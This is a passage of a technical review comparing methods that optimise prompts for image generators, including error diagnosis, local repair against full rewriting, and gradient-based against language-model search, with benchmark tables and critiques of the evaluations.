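2. It writes yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes, states, positions and background, then answers them from the image. Each error comes with a type and a short explanation.
3. In parallel, it writes a detailed caption of the image and compares the caption with the prompt. This can reveal things that no question covered, such as an unwanted coffee table.
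4. It merges the errors from both checks into one list, looking again at the image and the prompt.
5. It maps each error to the sentence pieces that seem to have led to it.

The search then writes several new versions of each piece identified as causing a failure and inserts each version into the full prompt. The generator produces images from these candidate prompts, and the multimodal model rates the images against the user's original prompt. The main experiments used 20 candidates and ten rounds.

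GenPilot next sorts the candidates into five clusters of similar prompts and estimates which cluster is the most promising. Every cluster starts with the same probability, 0.2. After each round, the program updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{L_j\,P_j}{L_1P_1 + L_2P_2 + \cdots + L_5P_5}$$

$P_j$ is the current probability for cluster $j$, and the likelihood $L_j$ measures how well the latest results support that cluster. Suppose the likelihood is 0.9 for one cluster and 0.6 for the other four. The first cluster's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and a second round with the same results raises it to 0.36. A single good round shifts the search only slightly, which gives some protection against a lucky image. Carrying the probabilities forward makes sense only if a cluster contains much the same kind of prompt from one round to the next.

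GenPilot draws a few prompts from the best cluster, generates images from them and stores the prompts, images, ratings and a summary of the remaining errors. This memory helps the model write the next round of candidates.

Ye and colleagues tested GenPilot on 264 prompts from DPG-bench, a collection of long, detailed prompts. They chose difficult ones, most of which had scored below 0.81. The table compares GenPilot with ordinary prompt engineering and a method that generates more images from the same prompt and keeps the best.

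| Generator | Original prompt | Prompt engineering | More images | GenPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 72.04 | 72.29 | – | 74.08 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 68.16 | 68.38 | 70.26 | 73.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 53.16 | 56.08 | 55.00 | 62.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57.24 | 56.49 | – | 61.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 58.81 | 58.81 | – | 62.89 |
| Sana-1.0 1.6B | 73.98 | – | – | 75.38 |

GenPilot raised the average score for all six generators, by 1.4 to 9.0 points. The two generators with the best starting scores gained the least. Some category scores fell while the average rose. With Stable Diffusion 3, attributes fell from 73.02 to 68.98 and relations from 84.01 to 79.55, so fixing some parts of a prompt may have damaged others.

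Generating more images from the unchanged prompt, which requires no diagnosis, achieved 41% of GenPilot's gain on FLUX.1 schnell and 21% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, used FLUX.1 schnell on the short prompts of GenEval. The full system scored 69.60, against 65.82 for the original prompts and 66.59 for prompt engineering. It scored 66.05 without the memory and 66.27 without the clustering. Both reduced versions still diagnosed the errors and mapped them to the prompt, but they scored slightly lower than prompt engineering. The diagnosis therefore seems to have contributed little on short prompts unless the system also had both the memory and the clustering.

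Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the error lists from 1 to 5 for accuracy and coverage. The question-based lists averaged 3.78, the caption-based lists 3.95 and the merged lists 4.62. Good captions appear to matter, because replacing only the captioning model with the older, simpler BLIP-2 reduced the gain on the 264 prompts from 5.16 points to 1.06. The grades cover only the errors found in the image, not whether GenPilot blamed the right piece of the prompt for them, and none of these ablations removed the mapping step.

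### Did the blamed words cause the fault?

A search usually tests a diagnosis by changing the blamed phrase and generating a new image. If the fault disappears, the diagnosis may still be wrong, because the noise sample may have changed too, or the same noise may have a different effect with the new text.

Suppose a fault appears in half of the images from a prompt. A rewording that has no effect will seem to fix the fault half the time if the program checks one new image, but only 6% of the time if it checks four and requires all of them to be free of the fault. The risk of being misled grows with the number of rewordings tried. If the generator gets a scene right in only 10% of images and the search tries 20 useless rewordings with one image each, there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear to work.

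A better test would use the same seeds to generate many images from two prompts that differ only in the suspected phrase. It would also change a different phrase for comparison, since almost any edit alters the picture a little. Chu and colleagues came close to this in their question-card experiment, where they deleted only the answer from the expanded prompts. Their result is strong evidence that the missing answer caused the failures.

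A failure may come from the noise rather than the prompt, so if an image already meets at least 72% of the requirements, TARA can leave the prompt alone and try a new seed. TARA also generates one image from each repaired prompt and keeps the repair only if that image scores higher than the original. The share of repairs it kept varied by type of fault, from 22.5% for missing or illegible text to 29.7% for missing objects.

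Those rates are weak evidence that each diagnosis was correct. If an image has a missing dog and a misspelt sign, the revised prompt may score higher because the dog has appeared, and TARA's figures then include the sign as a kept repair too. Some of the improvements must be luck, as each comparison used only two images, and a good repair may have failed because of an unlucky noise sample.

The generator may also be unable to draw what even a clear prompt asks for. Liu, Ma and colleagues attribute most of TARA's remaining failures to this, especially with large numbers of objects, rare poses and long pieces of text. Liu, Ji and colleagues give the example of exactly 15 identical objects. On GenEval with FLUX.1 schnell, GenPilot raised the position score from 29.00 to 41.50 but the counting score only from 59.06 to 60.62. A critic that must always name a responsible phrase will name one in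 these cases too, although changing it would not help.

### When a reflective optimiser blames the wrong thing

In an experiment on text prompts, diagnosis went badly wrong even though the correct answers were known. The experiment used GEPA, the reflective optimiser from the RATTPO comparison, this time with full records of what went wrong. *GEPA* argues that a language model can learn more from written reflection on such records than from a score alone.

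Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, ran GEPA on school maths problems, starting from the prompt that GEPA's developers supply. This prompt is defective because it puts the final answer before the working, so the model has to answer before it has done any reasoning. Qwen3-4B solved 23.81% of the problems with this prompt and 85.59% when the researchers put the working first.

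GEPA never identified the defect, which was a field order that put the answer before the working. The reflecting model, Qwen3-8B, attributed the wrong answers to poor reasoning and wrote instructions to break problems into parts and check each calculation. These instructions are sensible, but they can't help if the answer comes first. After optimisation, accuracy had fallen to 13.50%. GPT-4o-mini, when used as the reflecting model, also failed to identify the field order, and accuracy was 23.43%, almost the same as at the start.

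GEPA can recover from a bad starting prompt in other cases. Starting from the same defective prompt, but with harder competition problems and a stronger model answering them, it raised accuracy from 38.67% to 44.00%. *ESPO* (2026) started GEPA from deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets, and the average score rose from 31.12% to 70.91%. One of these prompts told the model to lean towards "negative" when it classified tweets. A language model can probably recognise that as a bad instruction just by reading it, whereas the order of two output fields looks harmless.

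A plausible diagnosis may also have little to do with the actual errors. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) describes a way to check this by replacing the real errors shown to the reflecting model with made-up ones and keeping everything else the same. If the prompts improve just as much, the reflection did not depend on what had gone wrong. Researchers could run this test with images by giving the rewriter a list of invented faults. The RATTPO experiments suggest this would be worth trying, since criticisms written without a score also helped in them.

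VISTA, Liu, Xia and colleagues' method, tests its diagnoses before accepting them. In most rounds, a language model proposes three possible causes of the failure, and a second call writes a separate prompt to address each. The program tries all three prompts on a small batch of problems and keeps the one with the largest gain. Starting from the defective prompt, VISTA reached 87.57%.

VISTA takes most of its hypotheses from a prepared list of common causes, including faults in the structure of a prompt. When Liu, Xia and colleagues removed the list and had the model propose causes itself, accuracy was only 22.97%, because VISTA could measure which hypothesis worked best but the right one was never among them. For image prompts, such a list would need to include an unlucky noise sample and a scene the generator can't draw, as well as the phrases in the prompt.

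## Is it better to repair the faulty part or rewrite the whole prompt?

Once a critic has found a fault, a search can change only the words related to it or have a language model rewrite the whole prompt. A local repair keeps the wording that already works. A full rewrite can reorganise a confusing description, but it can also drop a detail the user asked for or add an unwanted one.

### Expanding what is missing

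VisualPrompter, which its developers presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes local repairs. It generates an image from the user's prompt and checks it with DSG questions. If every question passes, the prompt stays as it is. Otherwise the repair has three steps:

1. A language model adds detail to each failed proposition, such as an attribute, an action or a position. It writes the additions as atomic propositions too.
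2. The model combines the old and new propositions into one prompt, using the user's own prompt as a guide.
3. The model adds a few words about style and quality, and the generator makes a new image.

*VisualPrompter* illustrates this with "an old man riding a unicycle". The model adds that the man is balancing and that the unicycle is upright and has a single wheel. The final prompt includes these details and ends with "high quality, 4k, outdoors, elegant". The user never asked for an outdoor scene, so even a targeted repair can add content.

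Across four generators and prompts from the DSG and TIFA benchmarks, the method raised the average share of questions that passed from 78.4% to 83.0%. The gain was smallest for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DSG (2.0 points) and largest for Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, on TIFA (8.0 points). Vision-language models from the same family found the faults and scored the final images, so part of the gain may have come from fitting the prompts to those models' judgements.

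Ten people also compared VisualPrompter's images with those from three earlier rewriters trained largely to make images attractive. For matching the prompt, they preferred VisualPrompter's images in all six comparisons, choosing them 43% to 60% of the time and the other rewriter's 24% to 39% of the time. For appearance, they preferred the other rewriter's images in five of the six.

### Local repair against free rewriting

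*VisualPrompter* also directly compares local and full rewriting on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table gives the percentage of DSG questions that passed. With feedback, the program changed the prompt or redrew the image only when the first image had a fault.

| Treatment of the prompt | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 72.1 | 73.8 (new image only) |
| Rewritten as a whole | 67.8 | 73.0 |
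| Expanded by proposition and reassembled | 71.9 | 77.0 |

Feedback added about five points to either kind of rewriting, and rewriting proposition by proposition added about four points with or without feedback. A full rewrite with feedback did slightly worse than generating another image from the same prompt. Regenerating helps because it is applied only to the faulty images, and it accounts for 1.7 of VisualPrompter's 4.9-point gain.

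A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an editor called StruPO that changes a prompt only by deleting, reordering and inserting words. Their main score averages the share of requested objects and the share of requested relations that appear in the image. When they let the model write freely instead, with the same training reward and scene information, the score fell from 80.7 to 73.7. Adding a fixed list of style words to the user's prompt scored 74.6, so StruPO lost its whole advantage over this simpler method when it wrote freely.

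The same researchers found that VisualPrompter's success depends on the kind of prompt. On plain captions of everyday scenes, it scored 83.3, the highest of all the methods, while adding the fixed style words scored 77.6. It did worse than the style words on two collections of prompts full of style terms, scoring 71.9 against 74.6 on Lexica and 53.3 against 76.8 on DiffusionDB. Human judges also found that StruPO matched the DiffusionDB prompts better, by 62% to 17%. However, VisualPrompter's developers and a third team both found that it improved results on the DiffusionDB prompts within the DSG benchmark. The shortfall of more than 20 points may therefore be partly due to how the first team ran VisualPrompter.

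Local editing has its own problems. One of StruPO's edits turned a person waiting by a building into "a waiting by the building person with an umbrella". On prompts of 40 tokens or more, the training stage that used image feedback slightly lowered the score. Ye, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that cautious editing can be too restrictive when a prompt needs to be completely reorganised.

A full rewrite makes more sense when the prompt leaves out something the picture needs, as in the tests where the generator had to infer content. It also works better when the rewriter has learned from checked examples. Liu, Ji and colleagues tried Qwen3-8B as a rewriter on their own benchmark, with Gemini marking the images. Images from the users' prompts scored 62.1, those from the untrained model's rewrites 59.7, and those from the same model's rewrites after FaithRewriter training 74.8. The danger therefore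 seems to come more from additions that nobody has tested on an image than from the length of the rewrite. *Boogu-Image-0.1* recommends leaving the wording essentially unchanged when a prompt is already clear and complete.

### A repair for each type of fault

VisualPrompter adds detail in much the same way whatever went wrong. In one case the user wanted a dining table above a bear. VisualPrompter's new prompt kept that request but added fruit, and had the bear eating it on the table, which makes the layout harder to understand. Liu, Ma and colleagues, who chose this example to show the advantage of their own method, TARA, argue that each type of fault needs its own kind of wording. TARA recognises eight types:

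| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Missing object | Name it, describe it briefly and put it in the foreground |
| Wrong count | Give the number as a word and a digit, and ask for separate, fully visible items |
| Wrong attribute | Put the adjective next to its noun and repeat the pairing once |
| Wrong relation | Describe a simple layout that fixes the position of both objects |
| Wrong action | Describe the pose, contact or movement |
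| Missing or illegible text | Quote the exact words and ask for large, clear letters |
| Wrong style | Strengthen the description of medium, lighting or mood, and leave the content alone |
| Wrong overall condition | State the viewpoint or composition explicitly |

After the diagnosis, a language model writes three drafts of a new prompt. The first enriches everything that failed without using the fault types, and the second applies the repairs in the table. The third keeps nearly all of the user's wording and adds the shortest clauses that might fix the faults. The model then combines the drafts into a single prompt, preferably under 70 words. The image generator never runs on the separate drafts, so TARA needs at most two images per request, one for the diagnosis and one for the repair.

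In its final step, TARA returns the repaired prompt and image only if more questions pass than before the repair. Otherwise, it returns the original pair.

### Repairing the cups

For "three red cups on a blue table", the image of two red cups on a bare floor scored 2/6. TARA's repair list contains the wrong count, the missing table and the skipped relation between the cups and the table. It leaves out the table's colour, but the rule for a missing object includes keeping the attributes the user requested.

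Under TARA's templates, the count repair might read "exactly three red cups (3), separate and fully visible". The object repair might specify a blue table in the foreground, and the relation repair might specify that the cups are standing on top of it. A fused prompt could be "exactly three red cups (3), separate and fully visible, standing on top of a blue table in the foreground".

What happens next depends on the new image:

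| New image | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three red cups on a blue table | 6/6 | Keep the repair |
| Three blue cups on a blue table | 5/6 | Keep the repair |
| Three blue cups on a bare floor | 2/6 | Return to the original |

In the middle case, the cups had the right colour before the repair but lost it afterwards. The rule compares totals, so it accepts a repair that causes new errors as long as it fixes more than it breaks.

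The score can also rise when a repair changes the request. In one of Liu, Ma and colleagues' examples, the user asked for a few white flowers with a few leaves behind them. The repaired prompt specified exactly two flowers and five leaves, and the score rose from 0.67 to 1.00. The user had given no numbers, though two flowers may well count as a few.

### TARA against VisualPrompter

Liu, Ma and colleagues compared the methods on prompts from the DSG and TIFA benchmarks, with four generators and three seeds. They used 200 prompts per benchmark for each seed. They used Qwen3.5-9B to answer the questions both during the repairs and for the final scores.

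| Generator and benchmark | User's prompt | Promptist | VisualPrompter | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSG | 61.7 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 69.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DSG | 65.1 | 61.3 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DSG | 74.5 | 71.5 | 78.6 | 81.8 |
| Janus-Pro, DSG | 71.7 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 80.6 |
| Average, DSG | 68.3 | 64.6 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Average, TIFA | 76.2 | 74.1 | 82.8 | 85.4 |

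TARA led by 5.6 points on DSG (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 6.5) and by 2.6 points on TIFA. Promptist and the other rewriters trained to make images more beautiful scored lower on average than the user's own prompt, and the drop was largest on the older Stable Diffusion models.

People compared TARA's images with those from the original prompts in 100 sampled cases. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, they thought TARA's image matched the prompt better in 62% of cases and the original in 18%. With FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 58% and 20%. They did not compare TARA with VisualPrompter, so the evidence that typed repair beats uniform expansion comes entirely from model judges.

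### How much comes from the keep-or-revert rule?

VisualPrompter has no rule for keeping the higher-scoring of the old and new images. Such a rule raises scores even when the repairs are useless. Suppose an image scores 4/6 and a pointless rewording is equally likely to produce 3/6 or 5/6. Always accepting the new image gives an average of 4/6, while keeping the better of the two gives 4.5/6, which is 8.3 percentage points higher.

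Some of that gain is real, because the user gets the better of two pictures. But it doesn't show whether the repair wording helps, and some of it may come from the judge's errors. TARA chooses images with the same judge model and score that are later used to evaluate it, so a repaired image that the judge wrongly approves can also count as a success in the evaluation.

Liu, Ma and colleagues addressed this by having four other models score the finished images. TARA still led VisualPrompter over both benchmarks, but by 2.4 to 3.2 points instead of the 4.1 under the main judge. On DSG, TARA's average fell from 76.4 under the main judge to about 74.5 under the four models, while VisualPrompter's rose slightly, from 70.8 to 71.2. This would be expected if the rule sometimes kept an image because of the main judge's mistakes. Three of the four models belong to the same Qwen family as the main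 judge and may share some of its errors. Under the fourth, Gemma4-31B, TARA's lead was 2.4 points.

The ablations on DSG prompts show what happens when TARA loses one part at a time:

| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full TARA | 82.8 | – |
| No fault types or typed draft | 79.0 | −3.8 |
| Always accepts the new image | 79.2 | −3.6 |
| One typed rewrite instead of three drafts | 80.6 | −2.2 |
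| Skipped relations and actions not repaired | 81.5 | −1.3 |

The first ablation is good evidence for typed repair, since both versions used the keep-or-revert rule. The rule contributed 3.6 points, almost as much as typed repair. If it contributed the same amount in the main comparison, TARA without it would have led VisualPrompter by only about two points on DSG. This estimate is rough because the parts affect one another. The four losses add up to 10.9 points, more than TARA's 8.1-point gain over the users' prompts.

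The paper also does not explain why full TARA scores 82.8 in the ablation but 76.4 in the main results, although it describes both as covering the same 2,400 combinations of prompt, generator and seed. The ablation chart names only three of DSG's ten prompt collections, with 60 prompts. TARA averages about 85 on those three in the main results, so the ablation may have used only this easier part of the benchmark. If so, it left out the collections devoted to counting and written text, where special repair wording should matter most.

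The paper does not give VisualPrompter the same keep-or-revert rule, which would make the comparison fairer. It also omits a useful baseline that generates a second image from the user's unchanged prompt and keeps the better of the two.

### Which faults can wording repair?

The next table shows how often TARA kept a repair and how much the image's score rose when it did.

| Fault | Kept, all generators | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1-dev | Janus-Pro | Mean gain when kept (points) |
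|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 29.7% | 29% | 29% | 31% | 31% | 13.3 |
| Wrong action | 29.0% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 26% | 11.4 |
| Wrong relation | 27.7% | 27% | 27% | 30% | 28% | 8.4 |
| Wrong count | 27.0% | 26% | 27% | 28% | 27% | 9.4 |
| Wrong overall condition | 26.5% | 24% | 28% | 26% | 27% | 7.5 |
| Wrong style | 26.3% | 20% | 20% | 37% | 25% | 8.0 |
| Wrong attribute | 24.5% | 24% | 24% | 23% | 26% | 6.1 |
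| Missing or illegible text | 22.5% | 21% | 20% | 27% | 25% | 4.8 |

Missing objects and wrong actions were the easiest to repair, and text was the hardest. The share of repairs kept is similar across fault types partly because all the repairs to a prompt are kept or reverted together. DSG's scoring also favours repairs to missing objects, because adding a missing table can earn three points, while correcting a misspelt sign usually earns one.

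Liu, Ma and colleagues describe text faults as nearly impossible to repair on Stable Diffusion and much easier on the newer generators. The difference in their results is smaller than they describe, with 20% to 21% of text repairs kept on Stable Diffusion and 25% to 27% on the newer generators. The 37% for style on FLUX.1-dev is even less reliable, because the whole experiment produced only 95 style faults.

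On DrawText, a set of prompts for images containing written words, TARA raised FLUX.1-dev from 75.0 to 86.3, Janus-Pro from 75.8 to 84.0, Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 53.2 to 60.9, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 57.7 to about 60. FLUX.1-dev scored higher with the users' original prompts than either Stable Diffusion model did with repaired ones, so switching from Stable Diffusion to FLUX.1-dev would have helped more than repairing the prompts.

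On CountBench, which tests object counts, TARA's gains ranged from 8 points with Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 17 with Janus-Pro. This looks better than GenPilot's tiny improvement in counting, but CountBench prompts also include questions about objects and attributes, which may explain some of the gain.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* reports substantial gains in text from rewriting, but it addresses a different problem from TARA, so the two results need not contradict each other. Users often ask a generator to "add a title" without giving the words, and a rewriter can supply them. TARA's text faults usually arise when the prompt already contains the words but the generator fails to draw them legibly.

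## How do gradient-based methods compare?

Gradient methods are difficult to use even with the generator's weights, because words can't change by small amounts and working backwards through every denoising step takes a great deal of memory. Wang and colleagues estimate 750 gigabytes for 50 steps, or about 15 gigabytes per step, so a generator that needs only a few steps would need far less. A program can also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, but this takes longer. Most researchers have instead shortened the calculation or replaced the generator with a simpler model, which makes the gradient easier to compute but only approximate.

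### A shortcut through the generator

Wang and colleagues' method, DPO-Diff, computes gradients through only a small part of the sampling process. The generator first runs normally from pure noise to an intermediate step. The program then records the calculations for one more step and estimates the finished image directly, skipping the remaining steps.

The estimate follows from the way diffusion models define a noisy image. At step $s$, the noisy image $x_s$ is a weighted sum of the finished image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

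$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_s$ is a preset number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the noise increases. The denoising network predicts the noise, and with its prediction $\hat\epsilon$ the program can solve the equation for the image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_s - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}}$$

If $\bar\alpha_s$ is 0.64, one value in the noisy image is 1.0, and the network predicts noise of 0.6 there, the estimate for that value in the finished image is $(1.0 - 0.6 \times 0.6)/0.8 = 0.8$. The program scores the estimated image and works backwards through a single pass of the denoising network, so the resources needed no longer depend on the number of steps.

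The gradient was weak near both ends of the process, probably because the image is almost pure noise at the start and almost finished at the end. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated it between steps 15 and 25 of 50.

### Mixing words

To get round the separate words, DPO-Diff temporarily lets a position in the prompt contain a mixture of several candidates. Each candidate word $i$ has an embedding $e_i$ and an adjustable weight $\alpha_i$ (unrelated to $\bar\alpha_s$ above). The generator receives the blend

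$$\tilde e = \sum_i w_i\,e_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha_i\,e^{g_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{g_j}}$$

where the $g_i$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, which make different words dominate the blend on different tries. This is the Gumbel-softmax method, written here for the setting that DPO-Diff uses.

If the candidates "cup", "mug" and "beaker" have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the random numbers are all equal, the blend is half "cup" and a quarter each of "mug" and "beaker". The weights can change by small amounts, so the score has a gradient with respect to them. If a larger share of "mug" would raise the score, the program increases its weight. After 20 updates, the program draws real words at random, favouring those with large weights.

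The blends may have little meaning for the generator, which was trained only on real words. Wang and colleagues also tried optimising the embeddings without tying them to candidate words, but the search had trouble converging even in toy examples. They suspect the gradient was too noisy for such a large space.

DPO-Diff keeps the space small by asking ChatGPT for at most five substitutes for each word. To improve an image, it looks for words with the opposite meaning and puts them in a negative prompt, a separate text that describes what to leave out. At each step, the network predicts the noise for both texts, and the generator combines the predictions:

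$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{negative}}$$

A larger $w$ pushes the image further from the negative prompt.

### Gradients against evolutionary search

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of searching this space: random search, evolutionary search, the gradient method, and a combination in which the gradient method supplied the first population for evolutionary search. They used 30 prompts and four random seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All four methods used CLIP to score the generated images against the user's prompt.

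The gradient method did better than evolutionary search with small budgets, but it levelled off sooner and evolutionary search eventually overtook it. Combining the two methods worked best overall. Wang and colleagues think the gradient method stalled because it drew its final prompts at random from the learned weights, which wastes evaluations once the weights are roughly right. Evolutionary search can instead refine a promising prompt.

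Because the searches shared a generator, score and set of words, this is fairly direct evidence that using a gradient can reduce the number of evaluations needed early on. But the experiment was small and used an old model, and the small vocabulary probably helped evolutionary search too, since it had few irrelevant words to try.

Some of DPO-Diff's improvement came from the kind of words it used, without any search. Adding randomly chosen antonyms to the negative prompt lowered the average CLIP loss, where lower is better, from 0.874 to 0.858 on prompts from DiffusionDB and from 0.861 to 0.840 on everyday captions. On prompts written by ChatGPT, the loss fell only from 0.816 to 0.813. Random synonyms in the ordinary prompt made the loss slightly worse on all three sets of prompts. In the main experiments, which used more prompts, the full method lowered the loss by 0.05 or 0.06.

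Human judges found that DPO-Diff's images followed the prompt at least as well as Promptist's in 79% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1 and 88% on SDXL. Promptist is a trained rewriter that mostly adds style words, so this result doesn't show that gradients beat black-box search.

### Replacing the generator with CLIP

Two other methods, PEZ and GCG, avoid the sampling steps by leaving the generator out of the search. In prompt inversion, they search for a text whose CLIP embedding points in the same direction as the target image's embedding. CLIP compares a text with an image in one short calculation, so its gradient takes little computation. The generator runs only afterwards, to draw an image from the finished prompt.

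PEZ comes from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. It keeps a "soft" prompt, a list of embeddings that can take any value, and repeatedly rounds it to a "hard" prompt of real tokens. Each update is

$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i - \eta\,\nabla L\big(\mathrm{Proj}(\xi_i)\big)$$

where $\xi_i$ is the soft prompt, $\mathrm{Proj}$ replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token, $L$ is the CLIP loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The program measures the gradient at the hard prompt but applies the change to the soft one.

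Keeping both the soft and hard prompts lets small changes add up. For example, suppose two tokens are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and a soft prompt starts at 0 and moves 0.1 towards 1 at each step. For the first few steps, the nearest token is still the one at 0. By the sixth step, the soft prompt has reached 0.6, and the hard prompt switches to the token at 1. If the program discarded the soft prompt after each rounding, the prompt would never leave 0.

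GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradients, was originally a method for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each token swap would lower the loss. It then randomly samples a batch from the most promising swaps, calculates the exact loss for each and keeps the best. GCG is also a hybrid, because it uses the gradient only to find candidates and then chooses between them by ordinary search.

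Running GCG on the generator instead of CLIP would take far too much compute. With the recommended 512 candidates per step, a 3,000-step run would require generating more than 1.5 million images for one target.

### Six methods on the same images

In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared these optimisers with two methods that need no gradients, PRISM (the black-box search with parallel streams) and BLIP-2 (a captioning model). They also tested random search, which swaps tokens like GCG but without the gradient ranking, and AutoDAN, which uses gradients to build a prompt one token at a time. AutoDAN can also take into account the probability a language model assigns to each next token.

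The researchers took 100 prompts from DiffusionDB and made ten images from each with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used each method to try to recover a prompt from each image, then made two new images from each recovered prompt with the generator. They compared the new images with the originals using FID and KID, which measure the distance between two sets of images using features from an image-recognition network. Lower values mean more similar sets.

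| Source of the prompt | FID | KID | Text similarity to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 209.8 | −0.001 | – |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.0385 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 caption | 270.1 | 0.0489 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.0482 | 0.346 |

The first row is a baseline for the others. FID is inflated when the image sets are small, so even new images from the original prompt score 209.8. KID doesn't have this problem, and PEZ does very slightly better on it than the captioner.

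AutoDAN with a language model had a text similarity of 0.355 and produced images closer to the captioner's level. GCG, random search and AutoDAN without a language model did worse on both images and text.

GCG and random search found prompts about as good as their eventual best within 25 steps. With 512 candidates per step, that is still up to 12,800 CLIP evaluations, which would be a huge number if each one required generating an image. PEZ improved more slowly but overtook them on text similarity within 100 steps. It was also faster per step, because it evaluates one prompt at a time. Its scores fluctuated widely, so the program had to save the best prompt along the way.

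### Why CLIP is a poor stand-in

All the token optimisers achieved their objective of high CLIP similarity to the target images. Their prompts scored higher than PRISM's prompts, BLIP-2's captions and even the original prompts that had produced those images. But GCG, which was among the best on CLIP similarity, was among the worst when judged on the resulting images. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor proxy for how the generator responds to a prompt.

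In one example, the target was a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss. GCG's prompt included the token "criticalrole", the name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons. CLIP may associate this token with fantasy creatures in general, but it doesn't specify this goblin's face, pose or surroundings. PRISM's prompt described a smiling green face among tangled branches.

CLIP works better as a stand-in when it matches the generator's own text encoder. *Visually Guided Decoding* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) tested this with VGD, a gradient-free method that also searches for prompts with CLIP. The similarity between target and generated images was 0.735 with the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses, and 0.655 and 0.626 with two other CLIP models. Those two were smaller, which may explain some of the drop, but the smallest didn't score the lowest. Many newer generators encode prompts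 with a full language model, so CLIP may be a worse stand-in for them.

Kim, Bae and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why token optimisers write such strange prompts. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(I \mid T) = \frac{P(I)\,P(T \mid I)}{P(T)}$$

where $I$ is the target image and $T$ is the prompt. $P(I)$ is the same for every prompt, so maximising the left side favours prompts with a small $P(T)$, meaning unusual text. VGD counteracts this by maximising

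$$P_{\text{CLIP}}(I \mid T)\;P_{\text{LM}}(T)^{0.67}$$

instead, where the second factor is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt. The strange prompts may have a simpler cause as well, since nothing in a CLIP score rewards grammar.

### Gradients, objective or language model?

PRISM and PEZ differ in several ways, so PRISM's lead doesn't show that gradients are useless. Unlike PEZ, PRISM both uses a strong language model that can take the target as input and evaluates images from a real generator during the search. A fairer test would change one factor at a time.

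Comparing GCG with random search comes close to isolating the effect of gradients. Both replace one token at a time, evaluate 512 candidates per step and use the same CLIP score, and they performed about the same. One possible reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while swapping a token is a large jump, so GCG's gradient-based ranking of tokens may be inaccurate. Williams and colleagues leave the question open. They also note that GCG had worked better than PEZ for attacking language models, whereas PEZ did better in their own experiments. The value of a gradient therefore seems to depend on the task and on how the search uses it.

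Running AutoDAN with and without its language model isolates that model's effect. Both versions used the same score and gradients, but favouring text that the language model rated as likely raised the results from the level of random search almost to that of the captioner. Ordinary language is probably closer to the text the generator was trained on, even when it does not raise the CLIP score.

Kim, Bae and colleagues found the opposite effect when they measured success with CLIP. On images from Lexica, VGD scored 0.735 with the language model and 0.768 without it, while PEZ scored 0.745 at the same prompt length. CLIP can therefore guide a search just as well without gradients. The language model made the prompts more readable but lowered the similarity. These results may differ from AutoDAN's because the measures differ. They evaluated the images with a second CLIP model, which may share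 some of the first one's biases, whereas FID and KID are based on a different kind of network.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) compares a gradient method, PEZ, with a language-model search, BGPS. To help developers find hidden biases, both methods looked for prompts that don't mention gender but still make a generator draw mostly men or mostly women. Classifiers inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 estimated how an image would turn out. PEZ followed the classifiers' gradient. BGPS had a language model write the prompt token by token and kept the candidates that did well on a combination of the classifiers' score and the language model's probability.

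Between 93% and 100% of PEZ's prompts revealed the gender, compared with at most 22% of BGPS's. After the researchers removed these prompts, at most 7% of PEZ's remained, which is too few to judge how well they worked. PEZ's prompts were also close to gibberish. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was about 1,400 to 2,700, compared with 50 to 164 for BGPS's.

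In a second experiment, on race, at least half of PEZ's prompts passed this check. BGPS shifted the images further in both comparisons on the original model, but PEZ shifted them further in all four comparisons on two versions that other researchers had debiased. A gradient can therefore be powerful when the text doesn't have to make sense, but an auditor usually wants to know which ordinary phrases cause a bias.

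### Newer comparisons

Language models mostly do better in more recent experiments, though the results for PEZ conflict. Kim, Bae and colleagues tested 32-token prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows the CLIP similarity between the target and generated images.

| Method | LAION-400M | MS COCO | CelebA | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption from LLaVA-1.5 | 0.513 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.580 |
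| PEZ | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.745 |
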